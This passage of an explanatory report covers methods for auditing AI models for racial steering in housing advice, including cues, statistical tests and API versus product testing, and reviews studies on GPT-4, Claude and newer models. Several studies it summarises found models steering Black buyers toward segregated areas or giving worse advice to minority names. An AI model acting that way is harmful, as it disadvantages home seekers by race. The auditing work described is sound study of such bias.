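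They recorded how each cue changed the answer to every prompt, then checked whether different cues changed the same answers. Different lists of Black first names had almost identical effects, with a correlation of 0.99. The effects of names and stated race correlated at 0.84, but the effects of dialect correlated with those of the other cues at only 0.49. The type of cue mattered more than the race. Answers correlated at 0.98 between Black and white users with the same cue, but at 0.66 between users of the same race with different cues.

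An auditor's conclusion could therefore depend on which cue she picked. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, one cue produced higher outcomes for Black users and another for white users, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. A single cue pointed the opposite way from the majority of cues in 32 percent of cases for race and 23 percent for gender. The majority is not necessarily right, but an auditor who used only one cue would not know that the cues disagreed.

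One reason is that models often miss the cue. The researchers also asked each model to guess the user's race. This is how often GPT-5.2 answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user:

| Cue | Guessed "Black" |
|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.3% |
| First name | 8.6–35.6%, depending on the list of names |
| Dialect | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% |

If a test with names finds no gap, the model may treat Black and white users alike, or it may not have connected the names with race. But a model can react to a cue without identifying anyone's race. OLMo 2 never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet dialect produced larger gaps in its answers than in those of the other two models. It may have been reacting to the grammar or the simpler sentences. A user who gets worse advice because of how she writes is just as badly off whether or not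 the model identified her race, although a court might treat it as a case about a proxy.

Names suggest social class as well as race, which brings back the matching problem. Lo took "white-sounding" and "Black-sounding" names from a well-known hiring experiment and looked up how educated the mothers of children with those names tended to be. On that measure, 11 of the 18 white-sounding names were in the top quarter for their race, while none of the Black-sounding names were. If an assistant recommended cheaper areas to people with Black-sounding names, the auditor could not tell whether it was responding to race or to class. Lo argues that a finding of no difference would still be informative, because race and class should push the recommendations in the same direction. That is reasonable, but if developers had trained the assistant to compensate for race and not for class, the two effects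 could cancel out.

A user's current address is even harder to interpret. It can be a proxy for race, but it is also a good reason for a different answer, since someone moving from Hicksville may want to stay near her friends. Some protected characteristics also change what a good answer is. A wheelchair user needs a step-free entrance, and a parent of three needs more bedrooms, so equal treatment doesn't mean identical lists. Lo faced this problem with rent vouchers, which New York City law protects and which affect what a renter can afford. Lo proposed checking whether mentioning a voucher led to better or worse choices among the homes that met the renter's needs.

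Comparing a Black user with a white user is also safer than comparing a Black user with one who gives no cue. Any extra sentence might change an answer, and leaving race out isn't neutral, since Llama and OLMo predicted that nearly all users without a cue were white. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that people really give and reporting the result for each cue instead of an average.

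### Repeating the same request

An assistant's wording is partly random, so the same request may produce Hyde Park now and Logan Square a minute later. This replicate noise has the same effect as the accidents that make human testers' results differ, but it is much easier to measure. An auditor can repeat the request to the assistant, whereas HUD had to send a third tester to estimate how often accidents happened.

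Suppose the assistant has to choose one of three invented neighbourhoods. The auditor sends 100 requests from a white user, another 100 identical ones, and 100 from a Black user:

| | White share of residents | White user | White user, repeated | Black user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm Park | 80% | 50 | 46 | 30 |
| Riverside | 50% | 30 | 33 | 34 |
| Old Town | 20% | 20 | 21 | 36 |

The total variation distance measures how far apart two sets of answers are. It uses the same formula as the variance in Meta's settlement. For the first white batch and the Black batch:

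distance = ½ × (|0.50 − 0.30| + |0.30 − 0.34| + |0.20 − 0.36|) = 0.20

The auditor would have to change 20 answers in one batch to make it match the other. A distance of zero means the shares are identical, and a distance of one means the two users never get the same neighbourhood.

The two white batches are 0.04 apart, although the request was the same. If the auditor repeated that comparison many times, the distance would average about 0.08. The average is above zero because batches differ by chance and a distance can't be negative. She should therefore compare 0.20 with about 0.08, not with zero.

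A permutation test shows whether chance could explain the rest. The auditor pools the 200 answers from the first white batch and the Black batch, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of 100 and calculates the distance between the groups. She does this 10,000 times. If race made no difference, the distance between the real batches should be typical of the shuffled distances. In this example, about 1.2 percent of shuffles would produce a distance of 0.20 or more, so the *p*-value is about 0.012, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

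To be significant, the distance has to reach almost 0.4 with 20 answers per user, about 0.17 with 100, and about 0.09 with 400. Samad and colleagues repeated each version of their request 20 times. Each answer contained five zip codes, which gives more information than one neighbourhood, but they could still have missed moderate differences within a single version.

Suppose the auditor makes ten such comparisons, using two kinds of cue in each of five cities. Even if race had no effect on the assistant's answers, she would have a 40 percent chance of getting at least one *p*-value below 0.05 (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.005, so the result of 0.012 is no longer significant.

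The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Lo used, is less strict. The auditor ranks the *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.005, the next with 0.010, the third with 0.015 and so on. She finds the largest one within its limit and counts it and every smaller one as significant. If her three smallest are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.012 and the rest are above 0.05, all three count. If 0.012 were the smallest and the rest were above 0.05, it would not count, because its limit would be 0.005. This correction limits the expected share of her findings that are false, while Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false finding. It makes sense for deciding where to look next, but before accusing a company based on one comparison, she should run that comparison again with new answers.

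She also needs more than one request. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel et al., 2024), a study by OpenAI staff, describes a user asking ChatGPT for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of answers varied with the user's name, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

If the audit includes many different requests, the auditor should shuffle the answers only within each request. Otherwise she would confuse the effect of race with the effect of a budget of $1,800 versus $5,000. Lo shuffled within requests and treated the 150 renter profiles, not the thousands of answers, as the sample size. An auditor who asks about one renter 1,000 times learns very little about how the assistant answers for other renters.

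Lo also decided in advance not to report a cue's effect as bias if it was smaller than the replicate noise, the variation among answers to the same request. That rule seems too strict, because it could dismiss a small, consistent disadvantage however strong the evidence for it. Repeating a request makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the variation among individual answers. The same rule would probably have excluded HUD's 2012 finding that Black homebuyers heard about an average of half a home fewer per visit.

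Lo estimates that the audit could have detected differences in rent of more than about $350 a month, but not differences of $50. The published *p*-values suggest that it was more sensitive. One difference of $17 had a *p*-value of 0.25, which implies a margin of error of roughly $30.

### Deciding what to compare

The distance between two sets of answers shows that they differ, but does not show that either user is worse off. To look for steering, the auditor can average the white share of the neighbourhoods recommended to each user, as HUD does. In the example, the average is 59 percent for the white user and 48 percent for the Black user.

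Averages can also hide steering, so the auditor needs both measures. If the assistant sent every white user to Riverside and split Black users equally between Elm Park and Old Town, the average for each group would be 50 percent, even though no Black user was sent to the same neighbourhood as a white user.

She may also want to know whether the assistant is recommending worse neighbourhoods to one user. Samad and colleagues scored zip codes with an index of seven census measures, including income, poverty, unemployment and rent. Higher rent raises the score because it is treated as a sign that the area is desirable, but it is a drawback for a renter with little money. Reporting price separately avoids this problem.

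None of these measures covers what the assistant writes about a place. Newsday could ask two experts to read the transcripts of its 86 tests, but 20,000 answers are too many for people to read, so researchers often use another language model to grade them. When Eloundou and colleagues told their grader which answer had gone to which group, it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often still did so after they swapped the groups. They got better results by hiding the groups and asking which answer would be stereotypical for, say, a woman.

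The researchers then compared the grader's ratings with people's, using small samples of answers. The correlation was 0.86 for gender stereotypes, 0.67 for stereotypes about Black users and 0.34 for those about Hispanic users. An auditor studying how assistants describe neighbourhoods to Hispanic users would still need people to read a large share of the answers.

An assistant may also refuse to discuss a neighbourhood's schools or safety, and refusing only some users is a difference in treatment too. Lo looked for refusals by searching the first 600 characters of each answer for typical phrases. This method detects open refusals but misses answers that leave out the schools without saying so.

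Some answers are unusable because the auditor's software can't read them. For the model Lo tested most, this happened to 4.7 percent of answers when the request had no cue and 2.4 percent when it had a Black-sounding name, a difference that chance would not easily explain. Discarding these answers could create a gap or hide one, so Lo recalculated the results as if the missing answers had been as extreme as possible, first in one direction and then in the other.

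### When the conversation continues

Home seekers often ask follow-up questions, and assistants can ask questions too. If the assistant asks a white user about her commute and a Black user about her credit score, the conversations stop matching at the second message. The credit question is already evidence of unequal treatment, like the Newsday agent's demand for a preapproval from only the Black tester. But any later difference in the recommendations could come from the users' different replies.

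Eloundou and colleagues avoided this by using only the first message of each chat. They explain that they could not replay a whole chat under another name, because the user might have written something different after another first answer. This keeps the comparison clean but misses any steering that starts later in the chat.

An auditor could instead send both users' follow-up messages from a fixed script. Both users would then say the same things, but they would soon be answering questions the assistant hadn't asked. A more natural method is to have another language model play the home seeker and to compare the lists at the end. Enforcement testers do something similar when they adapt to what an agent tells them. The conversations will vary more, so the auditor will need more of them. If the model is told that it is playing a Black woman, it might ask for different things, so the auditor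 should leave that out and add the identity cue herself.

OpenAI already uses related methods to test for safety. It tested GPT-5.5 Instant in conversations with simulated users that changed in response to the model's answers. For GPT-5.5, it took real conversations, removed identifying details and had the new model rewrite only the last answer, to see how often the model produced disallowed content. To test for discrimination, OpenAI could do the same with each conversation under two different names. Everything else before the last answer would be identical, but the comparison would miss any bias in the earlier answers, because both copies would contain it.

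### Testing the model or the product

Researchers usually reach a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it requests. Lo used an API to give the models 120 real New York listings for each renter. The 9,945 requests cost $57. The models got the same listings in the same order for both renters in a pair, so a consistent difference had to come from how the model chose among them. But if a live product leaves out a cheap apartment, the model may have passed over it or the product's search may never have found it. A live product's listings also change, so nobody can repeat the test a week later.

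But a fixed candidate set means the assistant doesn't decide where to look, and an agent does much of the steering through that decision. An assistant might choose fairly from 120 listings and still search different parts of the city for different users. Samad and colleagues let the models decide where to look by asking for zip codes without supplying options.

Using the API also leaves out parts of the product. A chat product can add filters and hidden instructions that greatly change what the user sees (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference by sending the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the website within seconds of each other. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Repeated runs agreed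 96.9 percent of the time through the API and 94.8 percent through the website, so an auditor testing the website may need more repeats.

Testing through the API instead of the website can change which model scores higher. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 92.8 percent through the API and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.5 percent. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 90.8 percent and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 93.9 percent. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the products' hidden instructions to their API requests, but this barely narrowed the gap in accuracy between the API and the products.

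They could not confirm that the website and the API always ran the same version of a model, which might explain some of the difference. They also turned off memory and, where they could, web search. An assistant may learn a home seeker's identity from memory and find listings through search, so the difference between the website and the API could be larger for housing requests than the one they measured.

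Testing the product is slower. Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 requests every three hours. At that rate, ten comparisons with 100 answers for each of two users would take about 40 hours. Companies' terms of service may also forbid automated requests. To test stored memory, an auditor needs several accounts for each cue, because a company may run different versions of its product on different accounts. With only one account for each race, she could mistake a difference between versions for discrimination.

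A fair housing group preparing a lawsuit should test the product, because that is what home seekers use. If the group finds a gap, it can run tests through the API with a fixed candidate set to help show whether the model's ranking caused the gap. Lo planned a small test of three consumer products but did not run it.

### Testing on real conversations

A company that runs an assistant has its users' real requests, while outside auditors have to guess what users ask. Eloundou and colleagues used 1.1 million English-language first messages that subscribers had sent to ChatGPT, mostly in late 2023, after software had removed personal details. They had six of OpenAI's models answer the messages as if the users had other names. The name was a realistic cue because ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 percent of chats at the time.

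Their main measure works like HUD's net measure. They took the share of pairs in which the answers fitted a harmful stereotype, such as education projects for a woman and engineering projects for a man, and subtracted the share in which the answers reversed the stereotype.

The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 percent for every model on randomly chosen messages. It was higher for some tasks, and exceeded 2 percent when GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, wrote stories. The quality of answers did not differ significantly by gender or race. GPT-4o mini produced about twice as many gender stereotypes when the name was in its stored memory as when the user had written it in a profile.

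Racial stereotypes were generally rarer, except in restaurant recommendations, where a user with an Asian-sounding name might, for example, be sent to an Asian restaurant. Housing was not among the study's nine subject areas, and recommending a restaurant was probably the closest task to recommending a neighbourhood. The study also could not detect a reaction to dialect, because the researchers changed only the user's name, not their words. Outsiders can't repeat the study on the same private messages, but OpenAI published instructions for imitating the profile feature through its API.

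OpenAI has since listed a first-person fairness evaluation in its system card, or safety report, for GPT-5.5. An average over every kind of chat would be of little use to a fair housing group, because results differed widely between tasks in the 2024 study. The group would need results for housing requests alone, broken down by identity cue, and a measure of how much the answers vary when the same request is repeated.

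## What tests of language models have found in housing recommendations

Researchers have tested language models on housing requests since 2024, and their results seem to conflict. When a model came up with the areas itself, its suggestions often changed with the home seeker's race. When newer models chose from a list of real New York apartments, a name that suggested race made almost no difference, but the models often passed over apartments that were cheaper and closer to work.

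### GPT-4 in ten cities

In *Racial Steering by Large Language Models*, Liu, So and colleagues (2024) sent 168,000 requests to GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. They asked where to rent or buy in the ten largest American cities where most residents are not white, and varied the user's race, gender, sexuality, family status and source of income.

Samad and colleagues summarize a study in which GPT-4 recommended mostly Black neighbourhoods to Black users and mostly white neighbourhoods to white users, particularly in more segregated cities. The areas it recommended to minority users also scored lower on an index of income, poverty, rent and other census measures. When users did not state a race, the answers most resembled those for white users, so a Black user would probably have got a different answer if she mentioned her race than if she didn't.

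GPT-4 also often recommended lower-scoring areas to users with a Section 8 voucher, a federal subsidy that covers part of the rent. These may have been the areas they could afford, but GPT-4 was not choosing among actual apartments, so we can't tell whether the higher-scoring areas had any they could have rented with a voucher.

Elizabeth Delmelle, a professor of city planning at the University of Pennsylvania, saw something similar in a single conversation with ChatGPT, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette. ChatGPT advised her against raising small children in most of Kensington, a Philadelphia neighbourhood, and told her which parts of West Philadelphia to avoid. She then said she was really helping a Black family and asked whether that changed the advice. ChatGPT recommended Kingsessing, part of which it had just warned her about, and described Kensington as a fine option. Her question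 invited a different answer, so this is weaker evidence than two separate conversations would have been.

### Seven models in four cities

Samad and colleagues tested seven models released in 2024 and early 2025 on housing recommendations for Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. They turned off web access, so the answers reflect what the models had learned in training. Each prompt told the model that it was a real estate agent advising a homebuyer from out of state. The prompt described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or white, or did not mention race.

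The prompts came in three levels of detail. The shortest gave only the city and the buyer's race. The next added one of four sets of preferences:

- a house with three bedrooms, a garage and a yard, for a family with two children and a dog
- a single-level house within budget and at most 30 minutes' drive from downtown
- a quiet, safe area with good schools and parks
- a lively area with public transport, shops and nightlife

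The longest prompt also told the model to infer the buyer's priorities and use them. The researchers ran every combination 20 times, which produced 2,880 answers per model and 20,160 in total.

To detect steering, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings. Here is an invented example for a Black buyer:

| Zip code | Black share of residents | Times recommended | Rank by share | Rank by recommendations |
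|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 70% | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 40% | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 20% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5% | 2 | 5 | 5 |

With *n* zip codes and a difference *d* between the two ranks of each, the correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

A value of 1 means that the larger a zip code's Black share was, the more often the model recommended it, and −1 means the reverse. Mistral Large scored 0.90 for Black buyers in Los Angeles when the prompt gave only the city and race.

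There were seven models and four cities, so each group of buyers could have up to 28 significant correlations at each level of detail. These are the numbers that Samad and colleagues found, divided by whether the model favoured areas with more or fewer residents of the buyer's own group:

| | City and race only | With preferences | With preferences and inferred priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black buyers | 6 more, 0 fewer | 6 more, 2 fewer | 5 more, 0 fewer |
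| Hispanic buyers | 5 more, 1 fewer | 1 more, 5 fewer | 1 more, 4 fewer |
| White buyers | 6 more, 0 fewer | 10 more, 1 fewer | 10 more, 0 fewer |
| All | 17 more, 1 fewer | 17 more, 8 fewer | 16 more, 4 fewer |

The researchers do not report correcting for the number of tests, but chance alone would produce only about four significant results in each column. Race clearly mattered in some models and cities, although most combinations showed no significant correlation.

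Adding preferences often increased the number of models with a significant result. Samad and colleagues think that developers' safeguards may catch a bare mention of race, while a preference lets the model interpret "good schools" or "community" differently for Black and white buyers. Their best evidence is from Chicago, where the buyers were described as a family who wanted a quiet, safe area with good schools. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 sent Black buyers to majority-Black zip codes on the South Side, many of which scored low on the opportunity index. Both models sent white buyers, Hispanic buyers and buyers of unstated race mainly to the North Side, where scores were higher.

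But the whole increase came from models that favoured areas with fewer of the buyer's own group, and most of those results were for Hispanic buyers. Another explanation is that the preferences drew all buyers towards whiter areas. If a model associates safety and good schools with white neighbourhoods, asking for those features will strengthen the correlation for white buyers and reverse it for Hispanic buyers, even if everyone gets the same list. This can't explain the results for Black buyers in Chicago, Los Angeles and New York, where some models kept favouring areas with more Black residents.

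It fits Houston much better. When preferences were added there, no model favoured areas with more Black or Hispanic residents for buyers of the same group, and several favoured areas with fewer. With the longest prompt, some models favoured whiter zip codes for Black and Hispanic buyers as well as for white ones. Samad and colleagues suggest that rapid gentrification in Houston may have weakened the association between race and place that the models learned, but they did not test this. They conclude that an auditor cannot assume a result from one city holds in another.

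The correlations have other weaknesses. The published *p*-values imply that each correlation covers only the zip codes a model named, which would be about eight for Mistral's 0.90. If a model gave Black buyers eight mostly Black zip codes equally often, and no others, the correlation would not show the steering. The correlations with preferences also appear to combine the answers for all four sets, 80 per buyer instead of 20, which would make weaker patterns easier to detect. Directly comparing the lists for Black and white buyers, as in a paired test, would have avoided most of these problems.

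In an earlier study of 800 listings in four cities, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) found that models' descriptions of homes were highly positive in tone, whatever information the prompt contained. Advertising copy is nearly always positive, though, so its tone is unlikely to reveal whom the writer expects to live in the home.

### Choosing from real listings

The studies by Liu and Samad had no list of available homes, so the researchers could not say what a home seeker had missed. Lo gave the models 120 listings for each of 150 invented renters. Each renter had a maximum rent, a required number of bedrooms, a maximum commute and a priority, such as low rent. For each renter, 40 listings met every requirement and 80 broke exactly one. The model had to recommend five.

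Lo tested three models from 2026: GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic. Luna, the cheapest, was tested on all 150 renters and the others on 60. The models rarely ignored a requirement. Luna's recommendations violated one 1.8 percent of the time, compared with 66.6 percent for listings picked at random. Luna was much better at meeting requirements than at choosing among the 40 suitable apartments.

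Lo measured this using strict dominance. One listing strictly dominates another if it is at least as good on rent, commute and bedrooms, and better on at least one of them. Take three invented apartments:

| | Rent | Commute | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3,600 | 28 minutes | 1 |
| B | $2,700 | 24 minutes | 1 |
| C | $2,500 | 40 minutes | 1 |

B dominates A because it is cheaper and closer to work. B does not dominate C, which has a longer commute but a lower rent. The measure therefore doesn't require Lo to decide how much money a shorter commute is worth.

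In 39.0 percent of its recommendations, Luna chose an apartment when the list contained another suitable one that dominated it. The median saving from the better apartment was $900 a month, and the median commute was 3.5 minutes shorter. The other two models had similar results.

A dominated recommendation is not always a mistake. A renter who asks for five options may want a second-best apartment in case the best is taken, so even a perfect assistant might include some dominated ones. A dominated apartment might also be sunnier or in better repair, although the models had no information about that. The share of recommendations that are dominated also depends heavily on the number of suitable listings. It rose from 17.6 to 51.1 percent when Lo increased that number from about 20 to about 89.

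The rent gap is more stable. It is the median rent of the suitable apartments a model recommends minus the median rent of the five best suitable apartments on the list. For a renter who cares most about rent, the best five are the cheapest five. In the tests that varied the number of suitable listings, Luna's gap stayed between $518 and $564.

Lo at first concluded that the models did not respond to renters' priorities, but withdrew this claim after a better experiment that kept the renter and list the same and changed only the sentence about what mattered most. When the priority was rent instead of commute, Luna recommended apartments that were $646 a month cheaper and 12 minutes further from work. Its choices clearly reflected the priority, but they still cost $606 more than the five cheapest suitable apartments. Telling Luna to minimise rent and use the commute only to break ties within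 $50 made no real difference. Claude Opus 5 behaved in much the same way.

Luna missed the cheapest apartment more often when the list was long, though Lo's experiments do not show why. When Lo showed Luna ten suitable apartments and told it to minimise rent, its five recommendations included the cheapest one 93.7 percent of the time. With 80 apartments, they included it 53.5 percent of the time.

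Lo tested for discrimination by sending each renter's request in four versions: with no name, with a white-sounding name, with a Black-sounding name, and with a mention of a city rent voucher. Lo compared each of the last three versions with the first on broken requirements, dominance, rent and commute. Only one of the 48 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Claude's rent gap was $27.60 smaller for voucher holders, which is in their favour.

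The recommended neighbourhoods hardly changed either. Luna's typical recommended area was 4.2 percent Black for a renter with no name and 4.7 percent Black for a renter with either kind of name. None of the 105 tests on the areas' income, rent and racial make-up was significant after correction for the number of tests. The largest hints of a difference were in Claude's recommendations to voucher holders, which were for areas about 2 percentage points less white, with household incomes nearly $6,000 lower. These differences are in the same direction as Liu and colleagues' finding, but with so many tests they could easily be due to chance.

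Lo's listings came from the expensive end of the market, which also limited how much the models could steer users. The recommended areas had a median household income of about $158,000, compared with $82,000 for the typical area of the city. About 38 percent of residents in the recommended areas were not white, compared with 76 percent in the typical area.

### Why the results differ

Lo suggests that this may be because the models did not choose where to look, but stresses that the study did not test that explanation.

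Other research suggests that a fixed list is not enough to prevent bias. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, asked 16 models a version of Liu's question in which the user said she was Black or white, but the model had to choose five neighbourhoods from a list of 20. Within a family of models, the larger ones tended to favour white users more in the quality of the areas they recommended, but they also tended to give less racist answers to a questionnaire about racial attitudes. Asking a model for its opinions is therefore a poor substitute for testing what it recommends, just as asking an agent whether she steers is a poor substitute for testing what she does.

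Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave models real mortgage applications and changed only the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants.

How a test indicates race may matter more than the list. Jung and Bowen stated the person's race, while Lo only signed the request with a name, and Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 connected a Black first name with a Black user in at most about a third of cases. Older models did react to names, however. In *What's in a Name?*, Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about named people, such as how to negotiate the price of a car. The models gave systematically worse advice for names associated with minorities and women, and the worst for names associated with Black women.

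Lo's models are also newer, and their developers may have trained them to treat users more equally. But GPT-5.2, which is only slightly older, still changed some of its advice in response to cues about race, so it seems unlikely that the latest models have stopped reacting to identity.

| | Liu and colleagues | Samad and colleagues | Jung and colleagues | Lo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Suggest neighbourhoods | Suggest five zip codes | Choose five of 20 neighbourhoods | Choose five of 120 apartments |
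| Cue | Stated race | Stated race of a client | Stated race | Name |
| Models | GPT-4 | Seven from 2024 and early 2025 | 16, mostly from 2024 and 2025 | Three from 2026 |
| Cities | Ten | Four | Ten | New York |
| Effect of race | Steering | Steering by some models in every city | More bias in larger models | Almost none |

Samad and Lo also conflict less than they seem to. In New York, the only city that both tested, just one of Samad's seven models significantly favoured areas with more Black residents for Black buyers when the prompt gave only city and race, and GPT-4o never did. Lo's renters also gave a budget and a maximum commute. The most similar buyers in Samad's study, who wanted to stay within budget and have a short commute, saw little steering outside Houston. Firm requirements may make a model rely less on race to predict what someone would like. Samad's results suggest that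 Lo might have found only a small effect even without the fixed list.

The studies differ in task, cue, models and city all at once, so none of them can show which difference matters. Lo proposes an experiment that would give the same renters and cues to the same model in three tasks: choosing from a fixed list, searching a database of listings, and suggesting neighbourhoods without a list. It would also compare stating a renter's race with signalling it through a name. With 150 renters, three tasks, two kinds of cue, two races and three repeats, the experiment would need 5,400 requests per model. Lo's main test of Luna used the same number of requests and cost less than $6.

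If the gap between Black and white renters appeared only when the model suggested neighbourhoods freely, the fixed list would probably be preventing steering. If the gap appeared in every task but only when the renter stated her race, that explicit cue would be the better explanation. The researchers should test whether the gaps differ, because one can be statistically significant and another not, even when they are almost the same size. They should also run the experiment in Chicago as well as New York, with a full range of rents. Including an older model that anyone can still download, such as Llama 3.1, would show how much has changed between generations.

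### Equal treatment and poor advice

In Lo's test, Luna's rent gap averaged $498 a month. A Black-sounding name changed the gap by about $8, which chance could easily explain. An auditor who ran only the paired comparison would have found nothing wrong, although renters of both races were getting expensive recommendations.

Like a paired-ad audit, a paired test cannot detect a problem that affects both sides equally. If Lee and Colpa had both visited an agent who hid her cheapest houses from everyone, their lists would have matched. The Fair Housing Act would not help them, because it forbids treating people differently based on a protected characteristic but doesn't forbid bad advice.

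An extra $606 a month can also hurt lower-income renters more. It comes to $7,272 a year, which is 12 percent of a $60,000 income but less than 5 percent of a $150,000 one. Lo's listings were mostly expensive, so the gap might be smaller for cheaper apartments. But if the gap is similar in dollars across the market, it would burden low-income renters most, and they are disproportionately Black and Hispanic.

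An audit therefore needs to measure how good the advice is as well as how much it differs between users. This is easiest when there is a complete list of options and the user's aim is clear. An auditor can't calculate a rent gap for a request like "a friendly neighbourhood", and someone who cares mostly about light or quiet might choose to pay more than Lo's benchmark.

### Places that nobody hears about

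Assistants can also leave out the same options for everyone. Lo describes a 2026 study in which Pitenin compared 2,208 answers from four assistants with a list of all 4,776 places to eat and drink in two parts of Bali. The assistants never mentioned 85.6 percent of the places on the list, and they recommended 93 places that had closed permanently. Places with more reviews, a website or published prices were more likely to appear, regardless of their quality.

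*Richer Output for Richer Countries* (2024) found that models' travel recommendations differed between locations in ways that mirrored existing economic inequality. Recommendations of places to live may show a similar pattern. Samad and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Dudy and colleagues as evidence of geographic bias in models. In Samad and colleagues' own tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes gave white buyers so few different zip codes that the researchers could not calculate a correlation.

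If an assistant never suggested a mostly Black neighbourhood to anyone, a paired test would find no difference between users. But people trying to sell or rent out homes there would lose out, much like the homeowners whom Redfin's minimum prices excluded.

An auditor can find this by keeping the user the same and changing the options. Two 2026 studies that Lo cites did this for hotels and doctors, randomly varying the features of each option to see which features affected the recommendation. An auditor could do the same with two apartments of equal rent, size and commute, changing only the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. The auditor would have to invent the neighbourhoods, because a model already associates a real place like the South Side of Chicago with much more than the facts in a prompt. But a model's recommendations might be fairer for invented neighbourhoods than for real ones.

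## Which remedies could work in a conversational assistant

Meta reduced the racial skew of its housing ads by counting who had seen each ad and adjusting its bids. To copy this method, another company would need four things:

1. an item, such as an ad, that it shows many times
2. a known eligible audience to compare the viewers with
3. an estimate of which group each viewer belongs to
4. a lever, such as a bid, that changes who sees the item next

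Ads inside an assistant could meet all four conditions, but other uses of an assistant meet fewer:

| | Ads in an assistant | Listing search ranked by a model | Free-text recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item shown many times | Yes | Some homes | No fixed item |
| Known eligible audience | Yes, once someone defines it | Users whose search a home matches | None |
| Estimate of viewers' groups | Possible | Possible on a listing company's own site | Possible, but the model might use it to steer |
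| Lever | Bid | Position in the ranking | No bid |

### Ads below the answer

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. The ads appear below answers on the Free and Go plans, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that they were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. Microsoft has ad formats for its Copilot assistant, and Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads. Google's AI Mode also carries ads, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*.

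OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) ban ads in ChatGPT for individual homes, whether for rent or for sale. A listing company may advertise its site if neither the ad nor the page it links to mentions a specific listing, and OpenAI may approve American mortgage lenders case by case. It does not place ads in conversations about a person's housing instability. Google, by contrast, shows home listing ads in its ordinary search engine, and in June 2026 it extended them to mobile results in all 50 states (Indursky, 2026, *Google, HouseCanary roll out home listing search results to 50 states*).

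OpenAI chooses ads partly based on what the user is discussing. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* explains that advertisers can supply "context hints" describing suitable conversations. If the user has left personalisation on, OpenAI can also use past chats and memory. Advertisers can target users by state, market area or ZIP code, according to The Keyword, and can upload lists of people to include or exclude. OpenAI had not added lookalike audiences as of May 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI adds custom audiences to ChatGPT ads as self serve expands*.

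Meta no longer lets housing advertisers select ZIP codes. OpenAI's ad policies set no separate targeting limits for listing sites or lenders and don't promise to balance audiences. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* promises "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting", and an uploaded list must match at least 25,000 users. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026) also forbid advertisers from uploading data about race or disability. But a lender whose customers are nearly all white could still upload those customers' email addresses without including any data about race.

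OpenAI already lets advertisers multiply their maximum bid by anything from 0.1 to 10 when the viewer is on an uploaded list, according to its *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*. OpenAI could apply multipliers itself to balance an ad's audience, as Meta does.

OpenAI could try to estimate users' race with BISG if it had their surnames and addresses. It could also estimate race from what users write. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) warns that an assistant can build demographic profiles from routine prompts and that a platform could use them to allocate housing opportunities. Many users would find this more intrusive than a guess from a surname. It may also not work well for race, since Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 rarely recognised Black users from an earlier conversation.

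Defining the eligible audience is harder. Suppose 50 percent of ChatGPT users in a city are Black, as are 60 percent of those who ask about renting. If a listing site's ad reaches an audience that is 55 percent Black, Black people are over-represented by 5 points compared with all users, but under-represented by 5 points compared with those who asked about renting. A system like Meta's would lower bids for Black users under the first definition and raise them under the second.

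People looking for a rental seem the better baseline, because they can use the ad. But OpenAI's software would have to classify which conversations were about renting, and it might identify some people's requests more reliably than others'. Ads also appear in unrelated conversations. SE Ranking, a company that sells ad tracking, collected 50,006 commercial prompts in July 2026 and found ads on 26 percent of them. Search Engine Journal reports that about 14 percent of the ads were no closer in subject to the prompt they appeared with than to a random one.

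Balancing the ads would not change ChatGPT's recommendations, because OpenAI runs the ads on separate systems from the chat model. A user could see a balanced ad for a listing site below an answer that steered her to the South Side.

### Listing apps

Zillow launched an app inside ChatGPT in October 2025, and Realtor.com followed in 2026 (The Professions Cloud, *Home Search Moved Into ChatGPT*, 2026). Apartments.com, which CoStar Group owns, has one too (CoStar Group, *OpenAI Features Apartments.com in GPT-6 Astra Apartment-Hunting Demo*, 2026). Realtor.com has also built its own conversational search with Google's Gemini (Brown, *Realtor.com Launches RealAssist Conversational Home-Search Experience*, 2026).

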